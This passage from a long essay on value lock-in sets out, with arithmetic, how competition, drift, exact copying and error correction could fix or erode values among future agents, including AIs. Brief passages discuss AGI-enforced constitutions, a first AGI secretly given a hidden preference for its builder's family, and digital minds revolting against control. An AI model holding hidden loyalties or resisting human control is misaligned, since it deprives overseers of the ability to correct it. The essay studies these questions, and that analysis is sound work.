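Christiano also grants that people who care little about the distant future will have less influence over it, though he expects this loss to happen only once. Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that a single loss could still forfeit much of the universe's potential value if people would have cared more about the long run after thinking it over. Wei Dai also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answers that they wouldn't have to, because they would have AI systems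 that knew as much as the rival machines about which resources were worth having. The difficulty is then to build AI systems that people can rightly trust with decisions they don't understand.

Carlsmith lists further exceptions:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or tyranny.
- Agents who care about humans have to protect fragile human bodies.
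- Rivals who don't mind value drift save the expense of preventing it.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Reckless agents may get ahead even when they are making mistakes by their own standards.

If the keepers' duty to give away part of their surplus binds every generation, keepers who postpone it have already abandoned it. Postponement works only for someone who wants as much giving as possible over the whole of history. The same is true of the leisure and consciousness in Bostrom's scenarios. A person can coherently want a great deal of leisure eventually, but if getting there takes 483 generations of unbroken work, the people in those generations lose the leisure that Bostrom feared they would lose.

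### Luck, coalitions and upheavals

Even if people's values don't affect how fast their wealth grows, each group's share of wealth can change by chance. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, points out that some people will invest in Google and others in Pets.com, a dot-com company that failed. When a commenter, Niel Bowerman, raised the same point with Christiano, Christiano accepted it and replied that his own argument only implies shares that are "static in expectation".

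That can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the population of 90 keepers and 10 defectors stays at 100, every copy is exact, and luck alone decides who leaves successors. The keepers' expected share stays at 90% forever. But luck will eventually eliminate one side, and since the expected share can't change, the keepers must have a 90% chance of ending up with everything and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. This is no loss to someone who wants to maximize the expected amount of good, but someone who wants to be sure that a value survives faces a 10% chance that it disappears entirely.

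Owners could reduce the risk by buying a slice of everything, as an index fund does. Tomasik objects that shares of wealth would still shift unless all investors did this, and that some investments, such as very young companies, are hard to buy this way. The second objection seems stronger. An owner of 1% of every asset keeps 1% of the total however other people bet, but investors can't buy 1% of a company they haven't heard of.

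Losses may also depend on people's values. Another commenter, Ben Kuhn, mentioned the world wars, which destroyed capital very unevenly. Christiano replied that wiping out half of all capitalists at random would leave each one's expected share unchanged. Tomasik answers that wartime losses aren't random. Values and bombing both cluster by country, and Germany's losses in the Second World War came partly from its rulers' values. In the terms of the Price equation, values are then correlated with fitness, so selection acts on them again.

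Coalitions are a more deliberate version of the same thing. Christiano concedes that if 10% of people held some value, everyone else might join together to eliminate it, and that machine intelligence would not change this. Tomasik compares this to taxes on the rich and to the balance of power among states, where weaker countries sometimes band together against a strong one because of its size and sometimes join it. Either way, the shares change systematically, but the direction is hard to predict.

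Finally, the rules of ownership may not last. Tomasik observes that almost every political institution that once looked solid has fallen, from the dynasties of ancient Egypt to the Soviet Union. Technology could survive such a collapse, so the question would still matter. The French and Russian revolutions overthrew a ruling class and redistributed its wealth, yet France soon controlled much of Europe and Russia became a superpower. An owner of 10% of the world's machines might still expect 10% of the power after such an upheaval, but only if the new rulers did not particularly object to that owner's values.

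### Does the argument already assume lock-in?

Postponement works only if the keepers still want to give when the time comes. If one in a thousand of their successors lapses each generation and none returns, then even with perfectly matched growth their share falls from 90% to 84% after 67 generations, 56% after 483 and 0.9% after 4,628. If instead none lapsed but the keepers fell 0.1% behind the defectors' growth each generation, they would keep a larger share in each case (89.4%, 84.7% and 8.1%). The keepers therefore have to be even better at passing on their value than at matching the defectors' growth. Passing it on could be difficult for agents who do nothing but grow for thousands of years. Carlsmith notes that an agent who comes to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage, so selection could favour such agents.

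The keepers also need the foresight to postpone giving until expansion is over and the ability to recognise when that happens, because they fall behind if they start too early. Once the keepers start giving, the defectors can keep building weapons, so the keepers' property is safe only if defence takes few resources or someone enforces the rules. Whether machines can keep their goals stable for that long, and whether defenders have the advantage in space, are separate empirical questions.

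If all these conditions held, the values in the population would stop evolving. Matched growth would remove the correlation between values and fitness, faithful copying would prevent values from changing as they are passed on, and secure property would keep coalitions from reintroducing selection. Only values present at the start would have a real chance of influence afterwards. This could count as lock-in under Forethought's definition if many more values might have prevailed beforehand. Christiano describes the outcome as a "crystallization of influence".

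This is a different kind of lock-in from the one Bostrom proposes, because many values could survive side by side without anyone having to choose among them. The agents must keep their own goals and the rules of property fixed. If everyone followed and enforced those rules permanently, they might amount to a singleton, since Bostrom's definition is broad enough to include a shared moral code. If the rules held only because no coalition was strong enough to break them, there would be no singleton, but the keepers could lose their 90% once such a coalition formed.

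## The case against stopping evolution

Bostrom's singleton and Christiano's patient investors would both produce a world whose values no longer change. Critics of that goal argue that no civilisation could reach it and that none should try. The first claim weakens the second, because if values can't be held fixed for long, there is no need to fear a tyranny that fixes them forever. Hanson mostly argues that fixing values can't be done. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it may soon be possible, so he worries about someone doing it too early.

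### Three ways for values to change

Hanson's posts describe three processes. Minds change their values as they live and learn, cultures change the norms they pass on, and influence moves from the holders of some values to the holders of others. Influence can move even if no one's values change, as when the defectors outgrew the keepers.

MacAskill warns in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could fix one set of values for as long as civilisation lasts, since software doesn't age and its owners can copy it exactly. Hanson answers in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality is far from enough to keep values fixed. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly, and people change over a lifetime. Software could last forever, but programmers keep altering what it does, and it tends to decay. Hanson also doubts that an AGI would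 keep its values in a separate module that learning would leave alone, as some people expect.

Perfectly protecting a machine's values would stop only some of the change. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson points out that digital minds modelled on human ones would take their main norms from their culture, as people do. A machine might keep a fixed wish to act honourably while its culture's idea of honour changed. It could also keep all its values and still lose influence to faster-growing rivals.

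Stopping evolution would prevent only shifts of influence, since these are the only changes that the covariance term of the Price equation covers. Making values permanent would also require protecting individual minds and keeping the culture from changing.

### What evolved minds would want

If nobody stops evolution, Hanson expects our descendants to acquire the direct desire for descendants that Bostrom thought possible. *On Evolved Values* (2021) argues that a creature that knew abstractly that it wanted descendants could work out how to have them in environments its ancestors never faced, where inherited habits might fail. Hanson calls the emergence of this desire one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

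Rules would not stop selection. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours those who please the mob. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who gain influence over it. This is a problem for Bostrom's plan to subsidise eudaemonic traits, because a subsidy for leisure favours whoever collects it, whether or not they enjoy the leisure. The plan could still work if enjoying leisure were the easiest way to qualify.

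Hanson also warns against mistaking present success for evolutionary success. Someone might make the colour purple more common today, but if her efforts leave people like her with fewer descendants than their rivals, promoters of purple become rarer and purple eventually declines. He applies this to people who build useful bridges at the expense of their own lineage, and asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts now and fewer later. The trade-off is less stark than it sounds, because the keepers continued to give as much as before even as they became a tiny minority.

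Hanson sees only one way to preserve values, which is to stop evolution or slow it drastically. This would take a strong civilisation-wide government, and it would work only until that civilisation met alien rivals. He also fears rot, in which a static society clings to its old values in a changing universe and falls further behind what it could have been. He concludes that stopping evolution is not worth these drawbacks. In an addendum, he allows that some equilibria might reward reproduction and other prized values together, though people might struggle to maintain those equilibria.

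Hanson later softened the prediction in *More On Evolved Values*. He suggests that the conscious mind works like a press secretary, professing values partly to attract allies. Different coalitions need different ideals to rally around, so evolved descendants might profess a variety of ideals, much as people do now. Their deeper decisions would still aim at long-term influence. This offers limited comfort to someone who hopes that our descendants will really love art and not just say so, although Hanson adds that the gap between professed and actual values has to shrink when others can watch closely.

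### Weak selection as a danger

Since 2024 Hanson has argued that the modern world already has too little selection. He uses the term "cultural drift" for changes in a culture's norms that make it less able to survive and that selection does not correct. This is broader than random drift, since activists may push the changes on purpose. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* traces the idea to an analogy with biology, in which selection between species matters more than selection within them.

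According to Hanson's *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026), adaptation requires variation, selection and reasonably stable surroundings, and all three have deteriorated. A few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, most of which often faced war, plague and famine. These merged into about a hundred national cultures and then into a few world cultures, which are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die. In the peasant era the economy took about a thousand years to double, and it now doubles every twenty years.

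The number of cultures alone makes a large difference to how often one dies out. If each culture has a 1% chance of dying out per century, about 3,000 out of 300,000 cultures will die out every century, and the survivors' norms will spread. With only five cultures, one will die out every 2,000 years on average.

Hanson thinks corporate practices can still evolve, because firms are numerous and often fail. He sees the problem in norms that a whole society must share, such as its basic morals, because a culture punishes people who try out different ones. Modern societies also give their highest status to activists who change those morals. His clearest example of the harm is falling fertility. By his figures, world births peaked in 2016 and population will start to fall in about thirty years, after which innovation will slow to a stop. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly observant Jews,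 double in number every twenty years. Early Christians kept up that pace for three centuries, growing about 33,000-fold.

The fertility decline is real, but it is one trend with many possible causes, and Hanson himself calls net drift away from adaptive norms plausible, "though not obviously" true. In *The sterile society*, Tan (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that competition pushes people and organisations to pursue proxies, which are simple, measurable stand-ins for their real goals, and that modern technology has made this selection so intense that it strips away the variety on which long-term adaptation depends. Both could be right, because songs, academic papers and city designs may compete fiercely inside a world culture that has few rivals.

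If Hanson's history is roughly correct, the last few centuries were an accidental test of the proposal to stop evolution. Selection between cultures weakened, and values changed faster than before. It was a poor test, because technology was also changing and hardly anyone was trying to preserve values, but it supports the arithmetical argument that removing selection is not enough to preserve them.

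In *The End Of Culture* (2026), Hanson rejects a return to the harsh conditions of the past and proposes to replace accidental cultural evolution with deliberate steering. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, build governments that achieve the goals they are given, and come to value adaptation more. One version would use betting markets to estimate a group's future success, pay its leaders when the estimate rises, and dismiss them when it falls. Bostrom also wants to control evolution, but he would make it favor our current values, while Hanson would adapt those values to what succeeds. Hanson's post *Cultural Scope* makes a more modest proposal, which is to reduce the number of practices that shared culture dictates so that less can drift. He admits that nobody understands well what determines that number.

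Hanson expects digital minds to face much stronger selection. Unregulated copying would soon push their wages down to subsistence, and poverty could then destroy them as it destroyed our ancestors. But if humans strictly controlled the values of digital minds, those minds couldn't form separate cultures, and drift would continue until they revolted. Hanson calls this a neglected downside of AI safety. It is a downside only to someone who wants that selection back, and minds working for subsistence wages are close to what Bostrom feared in his drudgery scenario.

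### Whether machines could hold a constitution in place

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers the objection that stopping evolution is impossible by describing how it could be done. A single dominant power would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and make all military and police machines obey it. It would store copies of the AGI in many places. As later versions learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on a court to interpret it.

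No firm or nation on Hanson's list could consult its founders in this way, so their instability is weak evidence that an institution that can would also be unstable. MacAskill also denies that past upheaval predicts future upheaval. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest. Death, new inventions and people's inability to choose their successors' values all contributed to past upheaval, and he thinks advanced technology could end all three.

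The procedure assumes that engineers can reliably give an AGI a goal and can tell whether its successor still has that goal, which Hanson disputes. It also preserves only what the constitution covers, so the culture could still drift unless the drafters foresaw which norms would matter.

### Freezing present errors

MacAskill's procedure, if it works, would preserve mistaken values as well as good ones. A civilisation that had fixed its values in 1750 would probably have kept slavery, and our values today may have faults as serious. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of factory farms, which did not exist in 1900 and now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. Much past progress came when mistreated groups protested. Farmed animals can't protest, and engineers might design digital workers who never complain and truly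 enjoy their servitude, even if it is wrong.

The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances when older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If each generation could choose its successors' values and made sure they shared its norms, society would lose this source of correction, even without a dictator.

The objection assumes that values left open would improve. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt this. Modern people naturally find that history has moved towards their own values, so that movement may not show improvement. The spread of liberal values might be an accident of which countries industrialised first or won the major wars, or it might rest on economic advantages that AI could reverse, as Dafoe also argued. Agreement today may also be misleading, because moral reflection has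 barely begun. Two people who start together are still close after each walks ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles.

A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose every moral question has one right and one wrong answer. In each century, a civilisation corrects any given wrong answer with probability $c$ and abandons any given right answer with probability $d$. If $p$ is the share of questions it has right, corrections and losses balance when $(1-p)c = pd$, so over the long run

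$$p = \frac{c}{c+d}$$

In the long run, a civilisation that already has 90% of its answers right gains from staying open only if $c$ is more than nine times $d$. One that has half of them right gains if $c$ is even slightly larger than $d$. If moral change is aimless, so that $c$ equals $d$, a civilisation that stays open will eventually have only 50% of its answers right, even if it started with nearly all of them right.

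Nobody knows $c$ or $d$. That is a reason to wait, because a civilisation can lock in its values later but can't easily undo that. But waiting keeps the choice open only if no rival locks in its own values first.

### A fossilized world and a permanent tyranny

Bostrom rejects removing variation because it would lead to a static society that bans individual experiments and enhancement and forbids any reorganisation of itself. He calls this a "fossilized world" and cites Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. The objection is much weaker against changing which traits succeed. He says a singleton could allow novelty because it could still step in later if a development turned malignant.

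Intervening late also has a drawback, because the defectors multiply in the meantime. If one keeper in a hundred defects and the defector's line grows by 10% per generation, a singleton could study the defectors for about 25 generations before they made up a tenth of the population. But it would then have to restrain eleven of them instead of one.

Keeping the power to step in later also does not remove the risk of tyranny, because critics fear that very power. Past tyrants died, faced rebellions or lost to foreign enemies, but a singleton, by definition, could prevent any threat from rebels or foreign enemies. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with the ability to upload his mind and staff the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might not need to spy on its citizens if it had designed them to be loyal. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that ultra-stable institutions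 could serve a wide variety of values, so a regime's ability to last would not be evidence that it deserved to last.

Bostrom acknowledges this risk but points out that a singleton could interfere very little in its inhabitants' lives. Whether that is reassuring depends on how the singleton forms, because a treaty among many countries and a victory by one army might produce equally stable regimes run by very different people.

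### MacAskill's middle position

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a stable period, perhaps many centuries long, in which a civilisation safe from catastrophe debates what a good life is before it does anything irreversible. He opposes early lock-in, and until the long reflection he favours free speech, political experiments and more cultural diversity. He also opposes unrestricted competition, because a society's high birth rate or fast growth doesn't show that it is morally better. He wants argument and empathy to decide which values spread.

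MacAskill doesn't think competition would allow this by itself, since the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress the rest. In passages that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes, he suggests international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a firm from dominating a market. He recognises a "lock-in paradox", because a civilisation would have to lock in some institutions to avoid a more thorough lock-in of its values.

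Hanson objects that a power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to limit nations, could take over and freeze values. He says MacAskill never considers this risk from his own proposals. Hanson agrees that competition might make values converge in the long run, but guesses that they would converge much faster under a central regulator. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

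The charge is a serious one because antitrust regulators can break up a company only where a state has authority over both, and no comparable authority exists over the largest countries. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes a possible substitute, a treaty under which countries verify that each other's military and police machines obey its terms. No single ruler could then use the system for private ends. But the treaty might be as hard to revise as any constitution, and Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton.

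Hanson's own steering proposals face a similar problem. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* (October 2026), he reviews four earlier authors who wanted to manage cultural evolution and finds that none explained how to stop leaders from pretending to do so while serving themselves. The psychologist B. F. Skinner came close to addressing this in 1971, when he answered C. S. Lewis's warning that man's power to remake himself means some men's power over others. Skinner thought this was inevitable and that societies needed effective counter-control over those in power, but he didn't propose a design. Hanson hopes market prices can provide that control and suggests trying them on corporate cultures first.

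Leaving competition alone could also lock in values. If some values are fittest in a stable universe, competition could eventually entrench them as firmly as a world government would, but no one would have chosen them. The argument for leaving competition alone is that lock-in would probably take longer and no one would have the means to impose a mistake on everybody at once.

### Facts and ethics

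Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could in principle learn whether a machine can keep its goals while it learns, whether static institutions decay, and whether people who reflect for longer come to agree. MacAskill and Hanson also disagree about urgency. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be. Hanson thinks the most dramatic predictions depend on one AI system rapidly overtaking everyone else, which he considers unlikely.

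Better forecasts would not settle every disagreement about changing values. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. In his account, Grace doesn't mind if she comes to enjoy different foods, but she wants to keep valuing having food she enjoys. When Hanson asks which change in values she fears, she suggests AI systems that only want to make a profit, and he answers that people already want profit. Hanson and Grace could agree about exactly what such systems would do and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

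How to read the model of moral error also depends on whether one takes today's values as the standard. For someone who does, there are no wrong answers to correct, so every change is a loss and freezing always beats staying open. MacAskill thinks today's values may contain grave mistakes, so he has to weigh corrections against losses. Hanson's rule that only adaptive cultures last limits what either of them can keep, but it doesn't determine which values are worth the effort of preserving.

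## Removing variation by exact copying

The most direct way to remove variation is to make every successor an exact copy of its parent. The copying would have to be extremely reliable. A single lapse among 100 keepers put defectors in the majority 49 generations later, and a larger population has more chances to lapse. If a billion keepers each leave one successor per generation for a million generations, they make $10^{15}$ copies. A 99% chance of no lapses requires a lapse rate below about one in $10^{17}$ per copy. No family or school copies its values that reliably, but computers might.

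### Voting among copies

A computer stores a record as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Suppose accidents flip any given bit with probability $p$. The computer can keep three copies of the bit and use whichever value at least two of them share. It then gets the bit wrong only if two or three copies flip. There are three ways to choose two copies out of three, so the probability is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3$$

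For small $p$ this is about $3p^2$, so an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the probability of that is about $10p^3$, or one in $10^{17}$.

Engineers have codes that need much less extra space than voting. Forethought cites the noisy channel theorem, under which encoding a long enough message at a small fixed multiple of its length can make the error rate as low as the sender likes. Computers can also protect calculations by doing each step several times on separate hardware and passing the most common answer to the next step. A calculation of $w$ steps needs about $w \log w$ operations to keep the error rate constant, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the extra work per step.

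This assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose one bit in a million flips, and one in a thousand of those flips comes from a shared fault, such as a bug in the copying program, that hits every copy at once. The vote is then wrong for about one bit in a billion, over 300 times as often as before, and adding more copies doesn't help. Forethought considers independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor that destroys the whole computer.

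### Repairs, checksums and backups

Flips accumulate, so the computer has to repair its copies before most of them go bad. Forethought refers readers to a calculation for one petabyte of data, or a million gigabytes. It assumes that each bit flips with a probability of $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ per day, a rough figure for ordinary computer memory, and that once a day the computer resets every copy to the majority value. Extending the same arithmetic to a trillion years gives these results:

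| Copies of each bit | Expected wrong bits after a billion years | Expected wrong bits after a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all bits | about half of all bits |
| 3 | 2 million | 2 billion |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 7 | $5 \times 10^{-15}$ | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ |

With five copies, the chance of any wrong bit after a billion years is about 1 in 10,000. An error becomes likely over a long enough period with any number of copies, but going from five copies to seven makes the record last about 20 billion times as long.

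The frequency of repairs also matters. With five copies, if the computer repairs them by majority vote once a month instead of once a day, the chance of a wrong bit after a billion years rises from 0.01% to more than 8%. Without any repairs, each copy of a bit flips five or six times on average, so the majority value is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Voting inside one building doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the building, so the scheme also keeps copies at five sites. Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and its staff restore the data within a day. The probability that all five sites fail on the same day is $10^{-15}$, which adds up to about 0.04% over a billion years. With only three sites, the record would survive for less than three million years on average. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte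 of data. A civilisation that did this with everything it recorded would be at a serious disadvantage against less careful rivals, but it could easily do so for a few crucial files.

Comparing whole records is slow, so computers often compare checksums, which are short numbers computed from all the bits of a record. If a copy's checksum doesn't match the original's, the computer discards the copy and makes another. A 64-bit checksum misses random damage about once in 18 billion billion cases. Bostrom suggests that uploads could avoid mutations by verifying several times that a copy matches the original before anyone runs it.

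These methods make accidental copying errors negligible as long as someone maintains the system. Over a billion years, someone has to supply electricity, replace worn-out hardware and run the votes. Error correction can protect the software of the machines that do this work, but it can't ensure that they keep doing it.

### Storing values as minds

A perfect record is useful only if it can hold something as complicated as a civilisation's values. Forethought points out that writing captures very little of what its authors thought, so nobody can find out what the Bible's authors would have said about a new technology. A stored mind, like the saved AGI in MacAskill's plan, would hold far more. The mind could be an upload of a founder, or an AGI that has discussed edge cases with the founders at length.

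Forethought considers the claims about preserving information solid, but is less certain that machines would keep pursuing the stored values. It is especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since the civilisation could stagnate completely. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, it thinks a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20% that this is possible. These are judgements, and the calculations about copying support only the claims about storage.

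Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, accepts the claim about storage but objects to its consequences. Each new North Korean leader brought a different personality and level of competence, despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. A digital ruler, like MacAskill's uploaded Stalin, would need no successor. The group therefore looks for ways to weaken error correction, such as adding random noise to the numbers that make up a neural network or building in regular restarts. It thinks nobody has worked explicitly on these properties of digital minds since Forethought described them.

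Neither remedy looks effective against a well-kept archive. Noise in one copy would disappear at the next vote unless it reached most of the other copies, and Formation Research admits that noise would probably make the system worse at useful tasks too. Restarts could even backfire by undoing any drift in the machines' values, which is why Forethought recommends frequently resetting machines to a tested earlier state. A restart would end a lock-in only if someone else could take control while the system was down.

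### Replicators that can't evolve

Engineers could also make errors fatal, so that no altered copy survives to reproduce. Bostrom credits the engineer Eric Drexler with proposing this in 1985 for replicators, machines that build copies of themselves. Each machine would carry encrypted building instructions and decrypt them before use.

The encryption would make every part of the decrypted text depend on every part of the stored text. In an ordinary text, one wrong letter can turn "share it now" into "share it not", which is still a clear instruction. If the text is encrypted this way, one wrong letter turns the whole message into gibberish, and a machine that follows it builds nothing that works. Encryption therefore stops mutants from leaving successors, although the error rate stays the same.

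Encryption therefore needs error correction alongside it. If a replicator has a million bits of instructions and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping when copied, 63% of its offspring would carry at least one error and fail. A checksum can also make altered copies fail. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a replicator that uses its checksum as an activation key and stops building, or destroys itself, if the key is wrong. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, describes machines that store no instructions and build only from instructions in an encrypted broadcast. These machines have no instructions to pass on, but whoever runs the transmitter controls all of them.

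Freitas and Merkle also recommend designs that break easily. Evolved organisms usually tolerate small changes because evolution built them through small changes, while a human design is more likely to fail when a part changes slightly. Freitas and Merkle expect replicators designed by evolutionary algorithms to be as tolerant as organisms are. Neural networks may also tolerate small changes, since engineers sometimes add noise to them during training to make them more robust. A slightly damaged artificial mind might therefore keep working with slightly different values, unless a checksum stopped it.

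However, these methods protect only the instructions. Freitas and Merkle report a concern that a robot arm with a construction error might build the same error into the arms it makes, even if the instructions never change. They compare this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their misfolding to other proteins without any change in DNA.

### Yudkowsky's argument about nanodevices and corporations

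The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such errors would matter much. Perry Metzger had predicted that natural selection would continue as long as competitors with heritable traits fought over limited resources. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) replies that the amount of selection matters. He argues that complex adaptations evolve only if all three factors in the Price equation's covariance stay substantial, and inheritance stays faithful, over many generations in which new individuals keep replacing a large part of the population.

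He argues that corporations don't inherit traits faithfully enough for the effects of selection to accumulate. A company's character depends heavily on its executives, who can't divide in two when the company creates a spin-off. If a company no longer resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection from that ancestor's time or earlier no longer affects it. Bankruptcy does remove incompetent companies, but people design the complicated features of the survivors. DNA, by comparison, is copied faithfully enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to last the 768 generations it needs to spread.

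Nanodevices, or molecular-scale machines, could pass on their traits faithfully enough for natural selection to work, but encrypting their instructions would leave almost no variation. Yudkowsky imagines a lucky prion-like error that shortens the time a device takes to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million. He adds that the devices would run out of raw materials after a small number of generations. Within about three days, a single device that doubled every 1,000 seconds would have more descendants than there are atoms in the visible universe. Once growth stopped, selection could continue only as devices died and others replaced them.

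The protection this gives depends on how often devices are replaced. A defect that has an advantage of one part in 100 million and starts in one device in a million takes about 1.4 billion generations to spread to half of the population. That is 14 billion years if each device lasts ten years, but about 44,000 years if each lasts 1,000 seconds, which is short compared with how long lock-in is meant to last.

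A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raises a more serious objection, granting that complex structures may need all of Yudkowsky's conditions to evolve but pointing out that simple changes don't. If each device has a circuit that stops it from copying itself indefinitely, a mutation that breaks the circuit in one device could let its descendants multiply without limit after a single step of selection.

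Values are vulnerable in this way. A defector only has to lose the duty to give, which doesn't require evolving anything complicated. The low heritability of corporate character doesn't protect values either, since a value that fades from parent to child disappears without any selection. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to doubt that nanodevices or companies will evolve elaborate new adaptations, but it doesn't show that their original purposes will last.

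He takes some comfort from the fact that most favourable mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare. Their chance of spreading is roughly twice their advantage. By this rule, a defector with a 10% advantage has about one chance in five of founding a lasting line. The keepers could then tolerate about five times as many lapses as the earlier calculation allowed, but limiting lapses to five in $10^{17}$ is hardly easier than limiting them to one.

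### Engineered bacteria

Biologists have already tried to preserve a designed function in reproducing organisms, whose cells copy DNA very accurately. By standard textbook estimates, the copying enzyme inserts a wrong base about once in 100,000 and then corrects most of these errors. Repair enzymes fix most of the rest, leaving at most about one error per billion bases after each cell division. Yudkowsky's figure of one error per 100 million bases per generation is higher, but a generation in humans and other animals includes many cell divisions.

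This is not accurate enough to keep engineered genes working. Bioengineers call a network of added genes a circuit. The circuit uses ribosomes and amino acids that the cell needs for its own growth, so cells with a circuit usually divide more slowly, as Byrom and Darlington explain in *Genetic controllers for enhancing the evolutionary longevity of synthetic gene circuits*. When a mutation breaks a cell's circuit, the cell gets those resources back and outgrows its neighbours. Cells with working circuits are in the same position as the keepers, and the mutants are the defectors.

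Safety devices fail in the same way. A kill switch is a circuit that makes a toxin so that engineers can control a population of cells. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* describes how mutations that disable the toxin let cells escape, and their descendants quickly take over. This closely resembles the commenter's broken stopping circuit. A mechanism for destroying defectors is subject to selection if every agent carries its own copy and the copies can change.

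Better copying alone doesn't help bacteria much. Suppose each division has a one in a million chance of breaking the circuit, and cells with broken circuits leave 10% more descendants per generation. In a large culture, the cells with broken circuits become the majority after about 121 generations, or five days if cells divide every hour.

| Chance of breaking the circuit per division | Advantage of broken cells | Generations until broken cells are a majority |
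|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 10% | 121 |
| one in a billion | 10% | 193 |
| one in a million | 1% | 926 |

Making copying a thousand times more accurate extends the circuit's life by only 60%, because the mutants multiply exponentially and soon make up for appearing later. Reducing their advantage to a tenth makes the circuit last more than seven times as long. In a small population, the circuit can last longer by chance, since a mutant may not appear for a long time. This fits the observation in *Modelling genetic stability in engineered cell populations* that broken circuits are generally not critical in laboratory experiments but often have significant consequences in larger projects, such as industrial bioreactors.

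Bioengineers have tried several ways to make circuits last. *Evolutionary Stability Optimizer (ESO)* presents software that designs DNA without the sequences most likely to mutate. Byrom and Darlington instead use a negative-feedback controller in the circuit itself. According to the review *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine*, their controller almost triples the functional half-life of circuits, which is roughly the time they take to lose half their function. That improvement is still far from permanence, and the review calls instability the most stubborn technical bottleneck for gene circuits.

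STABLES, another strategy described in the review, resembles Drexler's. It links an engineered gene to one that the cell needs to survive. A mutation that destroys both genes kills the cell, so the mutation can't spread. But a mutation that disables only the engineered gene could still spread.

*Designing and engineering evolutionary robust genetic circuits* reports an experiment in which researchers let bacteria with two different circuits evolve, identified the mutations that destroyed the circuits' function, and redesigned the circuits to see whether they would last longer. The researchers write that conditions would ideally favour the cells whose circuits work, which is Bostrom's preferred remedy on a small scale. But such conditions are often difficult to design and have to be different for each circuit.

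Unlike in biology, errors in digital copying can be so rare that none ever occurs. If a billion machines each had one chance in $10^{17}$ of a copying error per generation, the first error would take 100 million generations on average. If that error gave a machine a 10% advantage, it would then spread through the machines as fast as it would through bacteria.

### What an exact copy doesn't protect

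Exact copying stops new variation from arising, but it preserves the original 10 defectors as faithfully as the 90 keepers, so the keepers' share still declines. It also preserves flaws in the first version, which a checksum can't detect because it only tests whether a copy matches the original. If someone secretly gave the first AGI a preference for its builder's family, every copy would have that preference, and a vote among them would be unanimous.

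Exact copying also doesn't stop deliberate changes. A majority vote among the copies can correct accidental errors because accidents rarely change most of the copies in the same way, but an editor can change them all and compute a new checksum. Forethought says that global catastrophes or intelligent action could still destroy a well-dispersed record. A civilisation could require three of five independent guardians to approve any edit, so that no single traitor could change the record, but its survival would then depend on the guardians still wanting to protect it.

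Finally, people or machines may interpret an unchanged record differently. Suppose a constitution requires equal treatment for every person, and centuries later uploads appear. Whether they count as persons could decide who holds most of the votes, and storing the word "person" perfectly wouldn't settle it. Forethought notes that most goals depend on other concepts in this way, and that it is unclear what happens to a goal when those concepts shift. A founder stored as a mind could rule on the question, but she would first have to learn what uploads are and how they live, and error correction doesn't stop what she learns from changing her values.

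## Whether minds that learn can keep their values

Any machine that does useful work in a changing world faces the same risk as the stored founder, because what it learns may change its values. Even if its hardware works perfectly, a mind can change by learning facts, replacing parts with better ones, rewriting its own code, or designing successors that may have little in common with it.

Recombining parts can change what a mind does even if every part is an exact copy. Suppose one module in a keeper contains the duty to give away its surplus, and another calculates how large the surplus is. If the keeper replaces the second module with a more cautious one that sets everything aside for emergencies, the giving stops, even though a checksum on either module would detect no errors.

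### Change without selection

In the Price equation, changes within a mind belong to the transmission term. We can treat a mind that never dies or copies itself as leaving exactly one successor, its own later self. If every mind is like this, $w$ is always 1, the covariance of fitness and values is zero, and the equation reduces to

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{E}(\Delta z)$$

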